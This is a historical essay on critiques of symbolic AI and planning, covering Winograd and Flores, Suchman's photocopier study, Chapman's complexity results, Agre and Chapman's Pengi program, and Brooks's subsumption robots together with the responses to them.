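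Claire O'Malley of the Open University made a less personal complaint in Wyatt, O'Malley and colleagues' *Book reviews*. She found the ideas stimulating but the book disappointing, since it promised a new theory of design and "didn't deliver". She also thought it caricatured AI research on language as a simple matching of words to things. Winograd's own early work supports her on this. Although his program SHRDLU dealt with a fixed list of objects, he wrote in 1973 that the meaning of a concept depends on its connections with all the others, and that people's categories are generally neither consistent nor complete.

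### The Coordinator

Winograd and Flores applied their theory in The Coordinator, an office message system sold by Flores's company. Winograd (1987) described it as an example of design based on what people do with language. The sender chose what kind of act each message was, and the program did not try to interpret the text. It kept track of what people had committed to do for each other. If Ann sends Ben a request for a budget by Friday, Ben can promise it, decline, or offer something else. If he promises, he later reports that the budget is done, and the conversation stays open until Ann says she is satisfied.

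This avoided the problem of machine understanding by leaving the understanding to Ann and Ben. But it also gave them a short list of categories that a designer had chosen in advance, which is what Winograd and Flores had criticized in AI programs. Ben might want to say something between a promise and a polite evasion, as people in offices often do. Christine Bullen and John Bennett, who studied how people used such programs around 1990, found that many users ignored the categories and used the Coordinator as ordinary e-mail.

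In 1994, Suchman objected on political grounds that a system which forces people to label their intentions serves to discipline and control them. Winograd replied that large organizations need some explicit structure to coordinate their work. Thomas Malone, who joined the dispute in *Commentary on Suchman article and Winograd response* (1994), had found in his research that partly structured messages were surprisingly useful. Both sides could be right, since a record of promises helps people coordinate and also helps a manager check up on them.

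The critique mainly influenced human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design for them. Winograd spent the rest of his career in this field at Stanford, where his students included the two founders of Google, according to the record of his oral history, *Terry Winograd* (2023). He had decided that ordinary language works because the listener is intelligent. IT History Society's *Terry Allen Winograd* quotes him as saying that since computers were not intelligent, other ways of communicating with them could be more effective. That was good advice for the machines of the time. Designers still cite the book. For example, Topos Institute's *Care at the Edge of Automation* (2025) takes up its idea that people who design technologies also shape the people who will use them.

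Winograd's book with Flores had much less effect on how researchers built AI. Winograd told Vendelø that for about five years he had no name for what he was doing, and that a computer science department couldn't give this philosophical work to its graduate students, who needed something concrete to build. The book offered AI researchers no new kind of program. By 2000, statistical methods had spread through the field anyway. When Winograd was a student, people argued heatedly about whether a computer needed full logical understanding to recognize speech, and nobody in his lab mentioned statistics. Now statistical programs were taking dictation with up to 90% accuracy, which he attributed to more data and computing power.

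## Suchman, Agre and Chapman on plans and action

Lucy Suchman, Philip Agre and David Chapman questioned the idea that people act by making a plan and then carrying it out. Most AI programs that acted at all worked this way, searching for a sequence of actions that would reach a goal and then executing it. While Winograd and Flores drew on philosophy and on Winograd's experience with his own programs, Suchman, the Xerox anthropologist who reviewed their book, had been videotaping people as they struggled with a photocopier. Agre and Chapman, graduate students at MIT's AI Lab, tried to build working programs based on similar doubts.

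### Two covers on a photocopier

Users had complained that a large Xerox copier was too complicated. Suchman watched new users in offices for about 20 hours and found that she was as confused as they were. Xerox hoped to solve the problem with an "expert help system". According to Duguid's *On rereading* (2013), the idea was that designers could make the machine understand its users if the users could not understand it.

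Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), the report on which she based her 1987 book, explained how the system worked. It asked what the user wanted to copy, chose a matching plan, and displayed the steps a few at a time. Sensors detected a few of the user's actions, such as opening a cover or putting paper in a tray. After each one, the program worked backward from the end of the plan to find what remained to be done, and displayed the instructions for it. This worked well when people repeated a job, because the program skipped any step that the machine's current state made unnecessary.

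Suchman recorded first-time users, often in pairs, because two people working together tell each other what they think is happening. She transcribed the tapes in four columns: what the users said and did that the machine could not detect, what it could detect, how it responded, and the designer's reason for that response. The first column was usually full of talk, while the second was nearly empty.

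One pair wanted two-sided copies of a bound document. They raised a large hinged device called the Bound Document Aid and put the document on the glass. The next display told them to slide the "document cover", a smaller part inside the device, to the left, but they closed the whole device instead. The program's plan required the device to be open, so the program went back to the instructions for opening it. The users assumed that a new display meant they had done the last step correctly, though one was puzzled because they had not slid anything but "just banged it down". They had to repeat the steps before they found the right cover.

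Another pair wanted four copies of a document with several pages. They loaded only the first page, and the machine made four copies of it and reported that the copies were ready. They then replaced the first page with the second. The sensors could not tell one page from another, so the program instructed them to remove the original and waited for them to do so, while they waited for the machine to copy the second page.

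Suchman concluded that plans are resources for action and do not determine it. Looking back in Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*, she said that a plan is useful but "doesn't literally get you from here to there." People consult a plan beforehand and use it afterward to explain what they did, but they have to work out what it means in the situation they are in. A shopping list, one of her examples, records what to bring home but not how to find things or choose between brands.

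The tapes show exactly where the help system misinterpreted people and what information it lacked, but they are weaker evidence about how people act in general. The first pair were trying to follow the plan and mistook one object for another, which an engineer could prevent by adding a warning. Suchman agreed that a designer could also add a check for missing pages, but considered this a substitute for what an observer learns by listening to the users.

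A planning researcher could also accept that no plan specifies every detail. The disagreement was over how people fill in the rest, and whether they make smaller plans to do it. Suchman's tapes don't settle that. Her book, like Winograd's, mainly influenced design. Anderson (1998), who directed a Xerox laboratory in Cambridge, England, called it a pivotal moment in understanding what social science could offer designers of computer systems.

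### Chapman's theorems

Chapman started out needing a planner for a larger system, and he decided to copy NOAH, a well-known planning program from 1975. He read the main account of it four times and made three misconceived attempts before he had a program that worked, but he did not know why it worked. In *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (Chapman 1985), published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1987, he reduced such planners to a simple one called TWEAK. He proved that any plan TWEAK returns will work and that it will eventually find a plan if there is one.

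A standard puzzle shows what these planners did. Block C is on block A, block B is beside them, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. Putting B on C first leaves A trapped at the bottom. Clearing A and putting it on B first keeps B from moving. TWEAK adds both moves without ordering them. It then schedules A's move last, because having A on B would block B's move, and adds an earlier step that takes C off A.

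Leaving the order of steps open avoids many wrong guesses, but the planner must then determine whether a fact will hold in every possible order. Ten unordered steps can happen in 10!, or 3,628,800, orders. Chapman found a test that avoids going through them one by one. It examines combinations of up to three items at a time, so ten steps require roughly a thousand checks.

The test works only if an action has the same effects every time. Suppose block D has room for two blocks on top, and a plan puts A, B and C there in no fixed order. There will be room for A if only one of the other two gets there first, but not if both do. Checking interfering steps one at a time misses this, and the number of possible groups of steps doubles with every step added.

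Chapman proved that once effects can depend on circumstances, deciding whether a fact must hold after part of such a plan is NP-hard. No known method for NP-hard problems avoids exponential growth in the worst cases, and there probably isn't one. He also proved that planning in general is undecidable, meaning that no program can always determine whether a plan exists. Kambhampati and Nau, in *On the nature and role of modal truth criteria in planning*, later corrected his companion test for what might be true, but TWEAK itself was sound.

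These results made the frame problem look harder in one respect. Reiter's 1991 axioms gave researchers a short way to state what an action leaves unchanged, but they did not guarantee that a program could quickly work out what was still true when the order of actions was undecided. TWEAK could do this quickly only because its descriptions of actions were so limited that Chapman called it "almost useless as a real-world planner".

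Chapman's theorems concern the worst cases, and they apply to any reasoner that faces the same problem, including a person. He listed three options for researchers: hope that practical cases are easier, accept plans that sometimes fail, or write special methods for particular kinds of problem. His results were a good reason to give up on an efficient planner that always works in every domain, but not to give up on planning. Chapman still went further, writing in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that in 1985 he and several other researchers independently came to think that activity does not require plans at all.

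### The bee that is chasing me

Agre reached the same view by keeping notebooks on his daily life. He recorded small recurring troubles, such as silverware slipping into the garbage disposal while he washed dishes, and found that AI's idea of planning did not describe how he dealt with them. He sought out Dreyfus and Suchman, and they started him reading Heidegger and the sociologist Harold Garfinkel.

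In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987) presented a program that played the video game Pengo. They explain, in a passage quoted in Spector's *Situated Activity*, that the game takes place in a maze of ice blocks. The player controls a penguin, and bees chase it and kill it if they get close enough. Both the penguin and the bees can kick blocks and send them sliding.

A conventional planner might label one bee BEE-7, record its coordinates, and search for a series of moves to kill it. The bees move partly at random, so this plan could be out of date within moments. Pengi instead used descriptions such as "the bee that is chasing me". These are indexical, like "here" and "now", because what they refer to depends on who uses them and when. The program's simulated vision found whatever currently fitted a description, a fixed set of simple rules chose an action, and the process started again.

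For example, a rule might be "kick the block beside me if it is lined up with the bee that is chasing me." The same rule covers any bee anywhere in the maze. If another bee takes over the chase, "the bee that is chasing me" refers to that one, and the program has no stored plan to revise.

This also helps with Matthew Ginsberg's objection to "universal plans", which specify in advance what to do in every possible situation. He criticized them in *AI Magazine* and extended his analysis to Pengi. A table covering every combination of 30 yes-or-no facts would need 2^30 entries, or more than a billion. One rule about whichever bee is chasing me can replace a huge number of them, but only where many situations call for the same response.

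Pengi played reasonably well, and its behavior looked planned even without a stored plan. This showed that organized behavior does not always come from one. But Agre later acknowledged that Pengi "did not provide the clear-cut alternative that we had hoped." It saw the maze from above, unlike an animal in a maze. It had no body and therefore no real location, so anything on the screen might matter at any time. It handled this by attending mainly to nearby objects, and it could keep track of a particular bee only by following it across the screen.

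Agre and Chapman had also chosen their program's descriptions in advance, as Winograd had chosen SHRDLU's categories. The game had only a few kinds of object, so success in it was little evidence that the approach would work in a kitchen. Rodney Brooks, at the same laboratory, was making a related argument with robots that operated in real rooms.

Suchman, Agre and Chapman accepted that people use plans. In *What are plans for*, Agre and Chapman (1988) contrasted a plan that a machine executes like a program with one that someone interprets like spoken instructions. For example, a driver told to turn left after the church still has to work out which building is the church. The second view is close to Suchman's idea of a plan as a resource, and Agre and Chapman had begun trying to build programs that used plans this way.

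### An argument about the word "symbol"

In January 1993, *Cognitive Science* devoted an issue to the dispute. Alonso Vera worked at Carnegie Mellon with Herbert Simon, whose own theory was being challenged. In *Situated Action* (1993), they answered the claims that symbolic models can't explain how people interact with the world and that plans and representations are irrelevant to everyday activity. They argued that programs like Pengi are symbol systems too.

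There is a good case that Pengi has representations under Newell and Simon's account of designation, even though it has no map of the maze. Something inside Pengi corresponds to "the bee that is chasing me", and what Pengi does depends on that bee.

Agre and Suchman both replied in the same issue, Suchman in *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993). Clancey (1993), in *Situated Action*, accused Vera and Simon of a category error. He denied that structures in the brain are the same kind of thing as the symbols that people write down and read, and whose meaning they argue about. He was willing to call words, smoke signals and neural maps "symbols", but he thought a science of symbols has to explain how these differ. Another paper, *Situated cognition*, credited Vera and Simon with rebutting many of the claims but argued that they had missed a more important one, and that the quarrel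 depended on old philosophical puzzles.

The exchange settled the fairly narrow point that Pengi is no counterexample to the physical symbol system hypothesis if "symbol" covers any internal state that designates something. But Vera and Simon's defense weakened the hypothesis. If it allows for a program with no stored plan and no map, it no longer supports the view that intelligent action needs either one. Newell and Simon had once remarked that rival theories in psychology were vague enough to absorb, but Simon could also absorb Pengi, which was a precise, working program.

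Pengi differs from a conventional planner whatever one calls their internal states. If the screen went blank for two seconds, a program with a map could continue from its last record of where everything was, while Pengi would lose track of the bees. The argument over what to call those states did not settle which kind of program copes better with a given task, or how much people rely on each method.

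### Why a critic needed a program

By 1997 Agre had left AI for social science. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (1997), he tried to explain why his former colleagues had found his criticism so hard to hear. When he told them about Heidegger, they answered that if his alternative was so good, he should use it to write programs that solved problems better than anyone else's. Many thought that the only legitimate criticism of someone's system was that another system performed better.

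He attributed this to training rather than bad faith. His own had taught him to see language as either formal or hopelessly vague, and to formalize whatever was vague. When he first read Heidegger, he treated the text as a specification for a machine, and it made no sense. He also understood the appeal of the standard, because a loose description cannot make a broken program work.

In AI, "planning" had a narrow meaning, which was building a data structure and executing it like a program, and a broad one, which covered any organized behavior. A critic who denied that people plan in the narrow sense therefore seemed to deny that human behavior had any order at all. Building a program that behaved sensibly without such a data structure did not solve this problem, because colleagues could say that the program was planning in the broad sense and so was nothing new. Vera and Simon's argument about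 symbols has much the same form.

This account of one trap is convincing, but it rests mainly on one man's experience and needs qualifying. Chapman's theorems were a criticism of planning programs, and other researchers took them seriously and built on them. Researchers also responded quickly to the Yale shooting problem, although Hanks and McDermott offered no better program. People in the field could therefore take in a proof or an exact counterexample as well as a better program. They had trouble with objections that took none of these forms, including most of those Dreyfus and Winograd raised.

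The field did not shut Agre out either. A foundation that supported military research paid for five years of his graduate study, during which he studied a good deal of philosophy and literary theory. Other researchers cited the Pengi paper widely. He suspected this was partly because the military had become interested in autonomous battlefield robots, and he noted that the paper's ideas soon reappeared under the name "reactive planning".

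Agre no longer believed that a critic could replace the field's foundations all at once. He recommended that critics work out what practical trouble a mistaken assumption ought to cause, look for that trouble in the systems people build, and ask why if it isn't there. He also kept trying to make some of his own ideas exact. *Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) offered partial formal tools for describing how the habits people maintain in their surroundings reduce the computation they need. For instance, a cook who always puts the knives back in the same drawer does not have to search for them or keep track of where each one is.

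## Brooks's case for robots without central models

Rodney Brooks shared some of Dreyfus's objections to symbolic AI, but he was a roboticist at MIT's AI Lab and had machines to demonstrate, so nobody could tell him to build something better, as colleagues had told Agre. He also knew the methods he was attacking. According to Jordanous's history *Intelligence without Representation* (2020), which borrows the title of Brooks's best-known paper, he had published several papers on planning and symbolic reasoning in the early 1980s. Brooks later told an interviewer that his mathematics had become too complicated to be what animals do when they move their limbs. He pointed out that an insect flies and navigates with only about a hundred thousand neurons.

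Brooks wrote *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991) for the Computers and Thought lecture at a major international AI conference. In it, he called Dreyfus's criticism of work on knowledge representation useful, but added in a footnote that this was not a "whole hearted embrace of all his arguments."

Brooks also had a more receptive audience than Dreyfus. Many AI researchers had moved toward Dreyfus's view by 1985, and McDermott publicly gave up logicism in 1987, the year Brooks finished "Intelligence without Representation". The robots therefore don't fully explain the better reception. Some researchers still objected. Patrick Hayes, McCarthy's co-author, wrote with two colleagues in 1994 that this perspective had its roots in sociological thinking that would "reject the entire fabric of western science" (quoted in Jordanous).

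### Sense, model, plan, act

Brooks called the standard design for a robot sense-model-plan-act. A robot built this way reads its sensors, builds a model of its surroundings, uses the model to plan its actions, and carries them out. The best-known example was Shakey, which researchers at SRI in California built in the late 1960s. Shakey's camera sent pictures to a separate computer, which added what it found to a description of the world in formal logic. A planning program called STRIPS used this description to find a sequence of actions, such as going to another room and pushing a block to a chosen spot.

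Shakey and two later robots, the Cart at Stanford and Hilare in Toulouse, used the most powerful computers their builders could get, but Brooks wrote, without giving timings, that they all operated "excruciatingly slowly". He said that much of the processing time went to perception and building the model and relatively little to planning, so a better planner would not have helped much. The Cart was so slow that shadows moved with the sun during a run and confused its estimate of where it was.

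The builders had also made the world easy to model. Shakey's rooms were well lit and bare except for large blocks and wedges, with each face painted a different color. Dark baseboards marked where the walls met the floor. Sometimes someone secretly moved a block, but usually only once in a run of many hours. Brooks thought researchers had concluded too much from success under these conditions. But he admitted that twenty years later no robot, including his own, had done in an ordinary office everything Shakey did in its prepared rooms.

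### Three layers of control

Brooks described his alternative, the subsumption architecture, in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986). A sense-model-plan-act robot can't do anything until all four parts work. Brooks instead built a complete robot with one simple ability, tested it thoroughly, and left that part of the program unchanged. He then added another layer on top for the next ability. Every layer runs all the time and has its own path from sensors to motors, though it may use the layers below.

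Each layer consisted of small modules, which were finite state machines. Such a machine is always in one of a few states, and it moves to another when a message arrives or a timer runs out. Brooks's modules needed at most sixteen states, and they could also store a few values and do simple calculations. They had no shared memory and sent each other messages over fixed connections, which he called wires. Each input kept only the latest message, so messages often got lost, but newer ones soon replaced them.

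A higher layer can interfere with a lower one through inhibition, which blocks the messages leaving a module, or suppression, which blocks the messages arriving at a module and substitutes others. In 1986 a single message blocked a module's messages for a fixed period. In later robots the effect lasted only two ticks of a clock, or about 0.08 seconds, so a higher layer had to keep sending messages to stop the lower layer from taking over again.

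The first layer avoids obstacles. A module called Sonar turns the readings from twelve sonar sensors into a rough map of the robot's surroundings. If something is directly ahead, Collide sends a halt signal. Feelforce treats each obstacle as pushing the robot away with a force that falls with the square of the distance, and adds up these forces. For example, if a person stands one meter in front of the robot and a wall is two meters behind it, the forces are 1 backward and 1/4 forward, which leaves 3/4 backward. If the total is large enough, Runaway sends a command to move in the direction of the total force. Turn then points the robot that way, and Forward drives it.

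The second layer makes the robot wander. About every ten seconds, a module called Wander picks a new heading at random. Another module, Avoid, adds this heading as a force to the total from Feelforce. Suppose the heading is north with a strength of 1, and an obstacle to the northeast pushes southwest with a strength of 0.5. The sum points about 29 degrees west of north, so the robot veers around the obstacle. Avoid's command suppresses Runaway's at the input to Turn, but Collide can still stop the robot.

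The third layer makes the robot explore. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, the Whenlook module inhibits Wander so that the robot stays put while it looks for a corridor of free space. Pathplan then sends headings toward the far end of that corridor, and these suppress the random ones. Brooks meant to find corridors with a pair of cameras, but the camera module was not ready, so he used sonar.

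Suppose the robot is exploring and a person steps in front of it:

1. The next sonar readings show something directly ahead. Collide sends its signal, and Forward stops the robot and resets Turn, which can now accept a new command.
2. Feelforce includes the person in its total. Avoid adds this total to the heading from Pathplan, and the result points to one side of the person.
3. Avoid's command suppresses any command from Runaway, so the robot goes around the person and does not simply retreat.
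4. A module called Integrate uses measurements from the wheels to report how far the robot has actually moved. Pathplan compares this with the goal and sends a corrected heading.

A sense-model-plan-act robot would have had to update its model and perhaps find a new plan, but Brooks's robot only had to add forces. An obvious weakness of this method is that forces can cancel. When faulty sonar readings led the robot to choose a goal behind a wall, it would stop where the pull of the goal roughly balanced the push of the wall. Whenlook then started a search for another corridor. This usually got the robot moving again, but no part of the program identified the cause of the stop.

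The controller did use representations. Sonar's map represented the obstacles around the robot, and Pathplan stored a goal. But the robot had no single model that all its modules shared. Brooks had not yet given up on models and plans. His 1986 paper listed eight levels of ability, and the higher ones included building maps, reasoning about identifiable objects, and making plans to change the world. He had built only the first two levels and part of the third.

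### Allen, Herbert and Genghis

Allen, the robot in the 1986 paper, was about 17 inches wide and 30 inches tall. It wandered for a few hours around a cluttered laboratory and a machine room without hitting anything, though Brooks noted that the people in its way had been careful to move slowly. With only the first layer running, it found an open space and sat there until someone came near. Two people could herd it through doors or between rows of disk drives. Most of its computing ran on a separate machine that communicated with it by radio, so Allen did not show that the approach needed little hardware. Two toy cars called Tom and Jerry were better evidence. Their three layers, which let them chase moving objects without hitting them, fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates.

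Herbert, a more ambitious robot, was supposed to wander into people's offices, take empty soda cans from their desks, and bring them back to where it had started. Brooks (1990) wrote in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that it had 24 slow 8-bit processors, 30 infrared sensors for nearby obstacles, a laser system that measured distances up to about 12 feet, and an arm with sensors on the hand. Jonathan Connell programmed it to store nothing for longer than three seconds, and its behavior-producing modules sent each other no messages.

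The modules coordinated through the world instead. The module that found cans drove Herbert until its arm was in front of one, but sent no signal to the arm. The arm started moving when sensors on the wheels showed that the robot had stopped. The hand closed whenever something came between its fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can and it would carry on as if it had found the can itself. Herbert followed rules to get home, such as turning left when going south through a door, and switched to a different set of rules when its fingers were holding something.

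According to Brooks, Herbert reliably found cans in tens of trials, picked up cans more than a hundred times, and navigated for many hours. But he reported only one run in which it did the whole job. He blamed the hardware, because the chips came loose from their sockets about every 15 minutes. He may well be right, but one complete run can't show that the separate skills worked together reliably.

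Genghis was a one-kilogram robot with six legs, 12 motors, 12 force sensors, six infrared sensors to detect people, two whiskers and a tilt sensor. Its first layers let it stand up and walk without sensing anything. Later ones adjusted its steps to rough ground, lifted its legs over obstacles, and made it follow a person. Genghis had no central record of the position of its body and legs, and different parts of the program controlled the two motors on each leg. Brooks said he had never had to change a layer once it worked. Of the three robots, Genghis gives the clearest support for his method, since walking over rough ground was a real problem and the robot did it with very little computing. It also shows how far the robots were from anything Newell and Simon had tried to explain.

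### The world as its own model

Brooks gave three main arguments for building robots without central models. The first is that "the world is its own best model." It is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot that senses the right things often enough does not need a copy. This is a good reason for Allen not to store the position of a person walking past. The argument is weaker for things a robot can't sense now, such as what is in the next room or what will happen tomorrow.

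Brooks's second argument was about evolution. By his dates, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first vertebrates 550 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. Humans have existed for less than a thousandth of the history of life. Brooks inferred that language and reason are "all rather simple" once a creature can move around and sense its surroundings well enough to survive, and that researchers should start with moving and sensing because they took longest to evolve.

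But how long an ability took to evolve is a poor measure of how hard it is to engineer. Brooks considered the objection that symbols were the key invention and sped up everything that followed, so researchers could start with them. He answered that robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his own. That comparison mainly concerned getting around, where everyone would expect his robots to do well, and it gives little evidence about language or reasoning.

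Third, he argued that abstraction hides the hard part of the problem. In "Intelligence without Representation" he gave the example of a program that represents a chair only as something a person can sit or stand on. A researcher has already recognized the chair and decided which of its properties matter, "leaving little for the AI programs to do but search". The right description also depends on the task. In a standard puzzle, a monkey has to move a box to reach some bananas, and the program receives a description of which things are above which. That description is no use for deciding whether the bananas are rotten.

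Brooks's example of this mistake was a program that Larry Roberts wrote at MIT in 1963 to turn pictures of blocks into clean line drawings. Roberts had painted the blocks well, controlled the lighting and chosen the background carefully. Other researchers assumed the problem was solved and wrote programs that started from line drawings, but by 1991 no program could get such clean results from a natural image. I think this is the strongest of the three arguments, because it explains how a field could make steady progress on its own problems without getting closer to a working robot. It resembles Dreyfus's point about programs that succeed when someone has limited the relevant data beforehand.

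Many readers took Brooks to reject all representation. In 1991 he called this criticism "invalid" and said he rejected traditional representations and explicit goals but allowed partial models for particular tasks. His example was Toto, a robot that Maja Mataric programmed to build a map as it followed the walls of an office. Each landmark Toto found got a small group of modules, linked to the groups for neighboring landmarks. When someone chose a destination by pressing buttons on the robot, a signal spread from that landmark through the links, and Toto used the signal to choose its direction.

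Toto could therefore plan a route to a place out of sight without using a central program to read its map. This made Brooks's position more reasonable but also less distinctive. The remaining disagreement was over whether a robot needs general-purpose descriptions that many parts of its program can use. Toto's map was not such a description, since it was useful only for navigation.

### Kirsh on tasks that need concepts

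In 1991, the journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed a reply by the cognitive scientist David Kirsh, *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (Kirsh, 1991), straight after "Intelligence without Representation". Kirsh described Brooks's challenge as the claim that 97% of human activity needs no concepts. He used "concept" to mean, roughly, the ability to recognize what different things have in common and to use that shared feature in new thoughts, including thoughts about what might have happened. Someone with the concept "red" can think of a red apple or red paint without seeing either one.

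Kirsh conceded a good deal. In a jigsaw puzzle, a player can look at the edge of a gap and find a piece that fits, without planning ahead, because a correct move never spoils a later one. Kirsh agreed that much of life might be like this, and that researchers should find out how much by building robots. But he argued that the approach works only when the surroundings show what to do next and mistakes are easy to undo. He listed five kinds of activity that often fail this test:

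- dealing with other people, whose behavior one has to predict
- preparing for events that are out of sight or in the future
- following advice or a recipe, which someone else wrote from a different point of view
- solving problems, such as making room for a new pot in a refrigerator
- creative activities, including much of our use of language.

Making tea combines several of these. A robot like Herbert might pour the water and stir the tea. But someone also has to work out how many guests are coming, whether there are enough cups, and how to stack them so they don't break on the way to the parlor, and the robot can't settle these questions from what is in front of it.

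Kirsh also argued that a robot that finds soda cans by a streak of red and a shiny circle has learned nothing that would help it pick up a coffee cup. A more abstract description would show what the two objects have in common. He doubted that simple priorities could manage a large set of goals. A robot could choose from a refrigerator by comparing its hunger with its thirst, but a person may skip breakfast because a friend has offered a five-course lunch.

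Brooks thought reasoning was too slow for most action. Kirsh answered that a speaker chooses among dozens of words within a fraction of a second, so using concepts can be fast. He also argued that higher mental skills may have evolved quickly because concepts are powerful, so their speed of development doesn't show that concepts are easy to build. Once people had language, they could pass on what they had learned much faster than genes could.

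These are serious objections, and most of them applied to Brooks's robots. Toto partly met one, Kirsh's question of how a robot could find its way back without some record of where it had been, but Kirsh wrote his reply in 1987 and 1988, before Brooks described Toto. Kirsh ends several of his other arguments by remarking that it is hard to see how a robot could do something without concepts, which comes close to what Papert called the "Unthinkable Fallacy". He also allowed that a creature might have concepts without any internal symbols that we could identify. His argument therefore shows that a household robot would need certain abilities, but not that its designers must use traditional symbolic AI to provide them.

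### Etzioni on software instead of robots

In *Intelligence without Robots*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni (1993) accepted for the sake of argument Brooks's claim that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but argued that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. He suggested operating systems and databases as additional test beds. Software costs less to build than a robot, takes less specialized skill, and makes it easier to run systematic experiments.

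A program doesn't need a body to follow Brooks's advice to use the world as its own model, because a shared computer can be a real environment. Another user may move or delete a file while the program is looking for it, so the program should check the directory and not trust an old list.

Brooks had given two reasons for insisting on a body. One was that it prevents researchers from deceiving themselves, because a robot has to cope with whatever is really there. Etzioni's proposal addresses this concern fairly well, since a researcher doesn't control what other users do. Brooks admitted that robot builders can cheat too, by simplifying the room. His other reason was that symbols have no meaning for a system without a physical connection to the world. Etzioni's proposal doesn't answer that, but it is a philosophical claim, and none of Brooks's robots tested it.

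### Which side the evidence favored

The best evidence for Brooks came from vehicles that other researchers built. In the early 1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a vehicle meant to follow a paved road using a camera. The first programs built a three-dimensional model of the road and planned a path along it, but the models were sometimes "ludicrously wrong". Under pressure to give demonstrations, teams at the company Martin Marietta and at Carnegie Mellon each dropped the model. They had the program find the road in the picture and steer to stay on it, and both vehicles drove successfully. By Brooks's account, the teams did this because they needed something that worked, so their results are more convincing than a demonstration by someone defending a theory.

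The Carnegie Mellon researchers then went back to complete models for the Ambler, a walking robot for exploring planets. Brooks treated this as a failure to learn the lesson. But they had tried both methods, and may have thought the new task needed complete models.

Brooks's comparisons with older robots were less conclusive. He said Allen did better than the Cart on comparable tasks with much less computing, even allowing for their different sensors. But the Cart had to work from camera images, while Allen's sonar measured distance directly. Nobody had run the two kinds of controller on the same robot and the same task, which would have been a fairer test.

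The main evidence for Kirsh's view was that none of the robots had taken advice, dealt with another agent's intentions, or applied a skill to a new kind of object. Brooks listed combining more than about a dozen behaviors as an unsolved problem. His group had taught an early six-legged robot to coordinate its legs in a minute or two, but an attempt to produce entirely new behaviors by simulated evolution had failed. He answered that it is unfair to say an elephant has no intelligence worth studying just because it doesn't play chess, and that nobody expects a medical program to climb mountains. That is a fair defense of an early research program, but Brooks also claimed that his approach could eventually explain all of human intelligence, and he acknowledged that this invited a stricter test.

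Brooks admitted in 1991 that nobody could yet say whether his approach would scale up, and said the same of symbolic AI. He rejected the compromise that several researchers were already building, in which simple layers handled movement and a planner sat on top, because he thought it only postponed the planner's limitations. He expected thought and consciousness to emerge, without anyone programming them in, from more complex versions of his own robots.

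## What robotics kept of Brooks's critique

Most robot builders chose the compromise that Brooks had rejected, putting a planner on top of fast, simple layers like his. Erann Gat, who built robots at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, explained why in *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998). He credited Brooks with setting off "a firestorm of interest in autonomous robots", but thought Brooks's approach had reached its limit with Herbert, the can-collecting robot. He knew of no record that Herbert had ever done its whole job flawlessly, and no later robot of that kind had matched its abilities.

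Gat quoted Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who had tried Brooks's design in 1991. They found that higher layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, so a small change to a low layer could mean redesigning the whole controller. Brooks had said he never had to change a layer once it worked, but replacing a motor may require it. Hartley and Pipitone also had little success getting modules to coordinate by sensing the world, as Herbert's did, because similar scenes can call for different actions. For example, a robot facing a soda can should pick it up if it is collecting cans, but not if it has just delivered that can.

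### Three layers

One early alternative was Tooth, a robot from 1989 about a foot long. It looked for styrofoam cups and carried them to a light bulb. Its higher layers gave advice to the lower ones instead of overriding them. Tooth ran dozens of trials without failing, though its task was easier than Herbert's. Its main drawback was that it could do only one job unless someone rewrote its program.

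At least three groups then arrived at nearly the same solution. They put a planner at the top, quick reactions at the bottom, and between them a sequencer that chose which reactions to switch on. One of the designers was Jonathan Connell, who had programmed Herbert.

Gat explained the division between layers by what each one stores. A stored map or plan can stop matching the world, which is why Brooks stored as little as possible. But a robot that stores nothing depends entirely on its sensors. If a sonar pulse hits a smooth wall at an angle, it can bounce away and never return, so the robot fails to detect the wall and may drive into it. A robot that stored the wall's position a moment earlier can avoid the collision.

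| Layer | What it stores | Typical job |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Almost nothing, or something that expires within seconds | Avoid obstacles, follow a wall |
| Sequencer | What has happened so far | Choose the next behavior, respond to failures |
| Deliberator | Predictions about the future | Search for a route |

Gat's robot Alfred used all three at a 1993 contest, where it had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. Alfred had a full map of the maze but not its own starting position.

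1. The controller drove Alfred up to the nearest object. The sequencer then had it follow the object's surface for two meters to check that this was a wall.
2. Alfred followed the wall, and the sequencer recorded every turn.
3. The deliberator compared the turns with the shapes of the walls on the map. Once only one place fitted, Alfred had its location.
4. The deliberator planned routes to the places where the coffeepot might be, and the sequencer carried them out by switching behaviors on and off.

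Alfred was the only robot to complete the event, and one person wrote all its contest code in three days. It had no sensor that could detect a coffeepot, so someone had to tell it when it was near one. Its planner tried every route, which was feasible because the maze was small.

Planning came back because, as Kirsh had argued, jobs like this involve places a robot can't see. But Alfred's success does not answer Brooks's point about abstraction. The designers had given Alfred a description of the maze as a set of wall shapes, and choosing that description was arguably the hard part.

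### Cog and the Roomba

Brooks tested his claim that the approach could eventually explain human intelligence. In 1992 his group at MIT began building Cog, a robot with a roughly human head, arms and torso. He reasoned that human-like thought would need a human-like body and experience with people. Cog learned to follow moving objects with its eyes, reach for things it saw, and turn a crank. The project ended in the early 2000s without producing anything like reasoning or conversation. By 2001 Brooks was wondering in print whether models of living things, including his own, lacked something fundamental.

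Cog's builders had only the computers of the time, so the project does not prove that the approach could never scale. But hardly anyone continued the work, and the claim faded without a decisive test. Cog's clearest legacy is in hardware. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, an essay from September 2025, Brooks recalls that some of his former researchers went home to Italy and started RoboCub, an open-source humanoid project that laboratories around the world have used to build dozens of robots.

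Brooks's approach did much better commercially. He founded iRobot in 1990 with Helen Greiner and Colin Angle, who had built Genghis. Its Roomba vacuum cleaner, released in 2002, had no map. It moved in spirals, followed walls, and changed direction when it bumped into something. It cleaned most of the floor by crossing the same areas repeatedly. Kirsh had conceded that simple control works where the surroundings show what to do next and mistakes are easy to undo. Vacuuming meets both conditions, since a missed patch does no harm and the robot will probably return to it.

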